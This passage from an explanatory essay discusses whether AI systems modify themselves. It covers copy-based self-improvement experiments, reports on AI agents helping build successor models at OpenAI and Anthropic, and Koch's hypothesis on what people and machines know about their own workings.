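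The difficulty of reading weights supports this objection, as does Zweiger's experiment, in which a model improved its weights by writing study notes rather than working out which numbers to change.

The objection is weaker against copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine made progress by trying changes on new versions of itself and keeping the old ones, so a bad change did little harm. In two rounds, an agent scored worse than its parent but led to better agents later. A person can't try out a new personality on a spare copy of herself, and parents who choose an embryo wait years to see the result. An AI can run many such experiments at once and get results much sooner. This advantage would shrink if the tests were slow, for instance if they had to measure how well an AI runs a company.

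### When AI helps to build AI

AI developers now use their models to help build new ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

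Some of the improvement may have come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). According to the same article, the researchers responsible for the main stage of GPT-6 Astra's training credited people with every key idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One of them said his main idea had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change.

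In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes an 11-week investigation by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report. *Iron Makes Iron* notes that some sceptics instead credit the company's growing spending on computing power, an explanation METR had considered and rejected.

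Whether any of this is self-modification depends on what counts as the system. A Claude or GPT model that writes code for training its successor isn't modifying itself, because its own weights don't change. If the system is the whole laboratory, including its researchers, computers and models, then it is modifying itself. It does so reflectively, because its members study how the models work and use what they learn to build better ones. People still control most of this process. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers set the priorities, judge the results and decide what to release, and that agents rarely did high-level planning.

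OpenAI uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI speeds up the development of future AI. It is sensible for a company to track this, but evidence of it doesn't show that any single model can rewrite itself. This speed-up is more like the growth of human science, in which each generation gives the next better tools, although in AI development those tools include better minds.

### Whether machines know the parts that people don't

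In his crossed-opacities hypothesis, Koch suggests that people and machines may have opposite blind spots. People know their goals and strategies better than their mechanisms, whereas a machine might have detailed access to its mechanisms but little ability to represent or revise the standards it uses to judge changes.

Koch sets conditions for claiming that machines show the reverse of the human pattern. The comparison should be between what a person knows about herself and what a machine represents about itself. Engineers can learn about a model by reading its weights or by using the tool that uncovered Claude's unspoken beliefs, but neither method shows that the model knows itself. The machine would also have to use its self-description to change itself, as a 3-LISP program can. Koch concludes that current systems don't yet justify the claim in general.

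The evidence suggests that language models may be closer to the human pattern than to its reverse. A hyperagent can read and rewrite its instructions, notes and working methods, which are much like a person's strategies. It can't change the weights that produce most of its thinking, and the Claude model that added 36 and 59 couldn't accurately describe what its own weights were doing. Hyperagents do have one advantage that fits Koch's hypothesis, since they can read the exact code that carries out their strategies, whereas a person has to rely on memory and guesswork. But people chose the tests the hyperagents used to judge every change, and the agents couldn't replace those tests in the main experiments, whereas a person can at least use one of her standards to question another.
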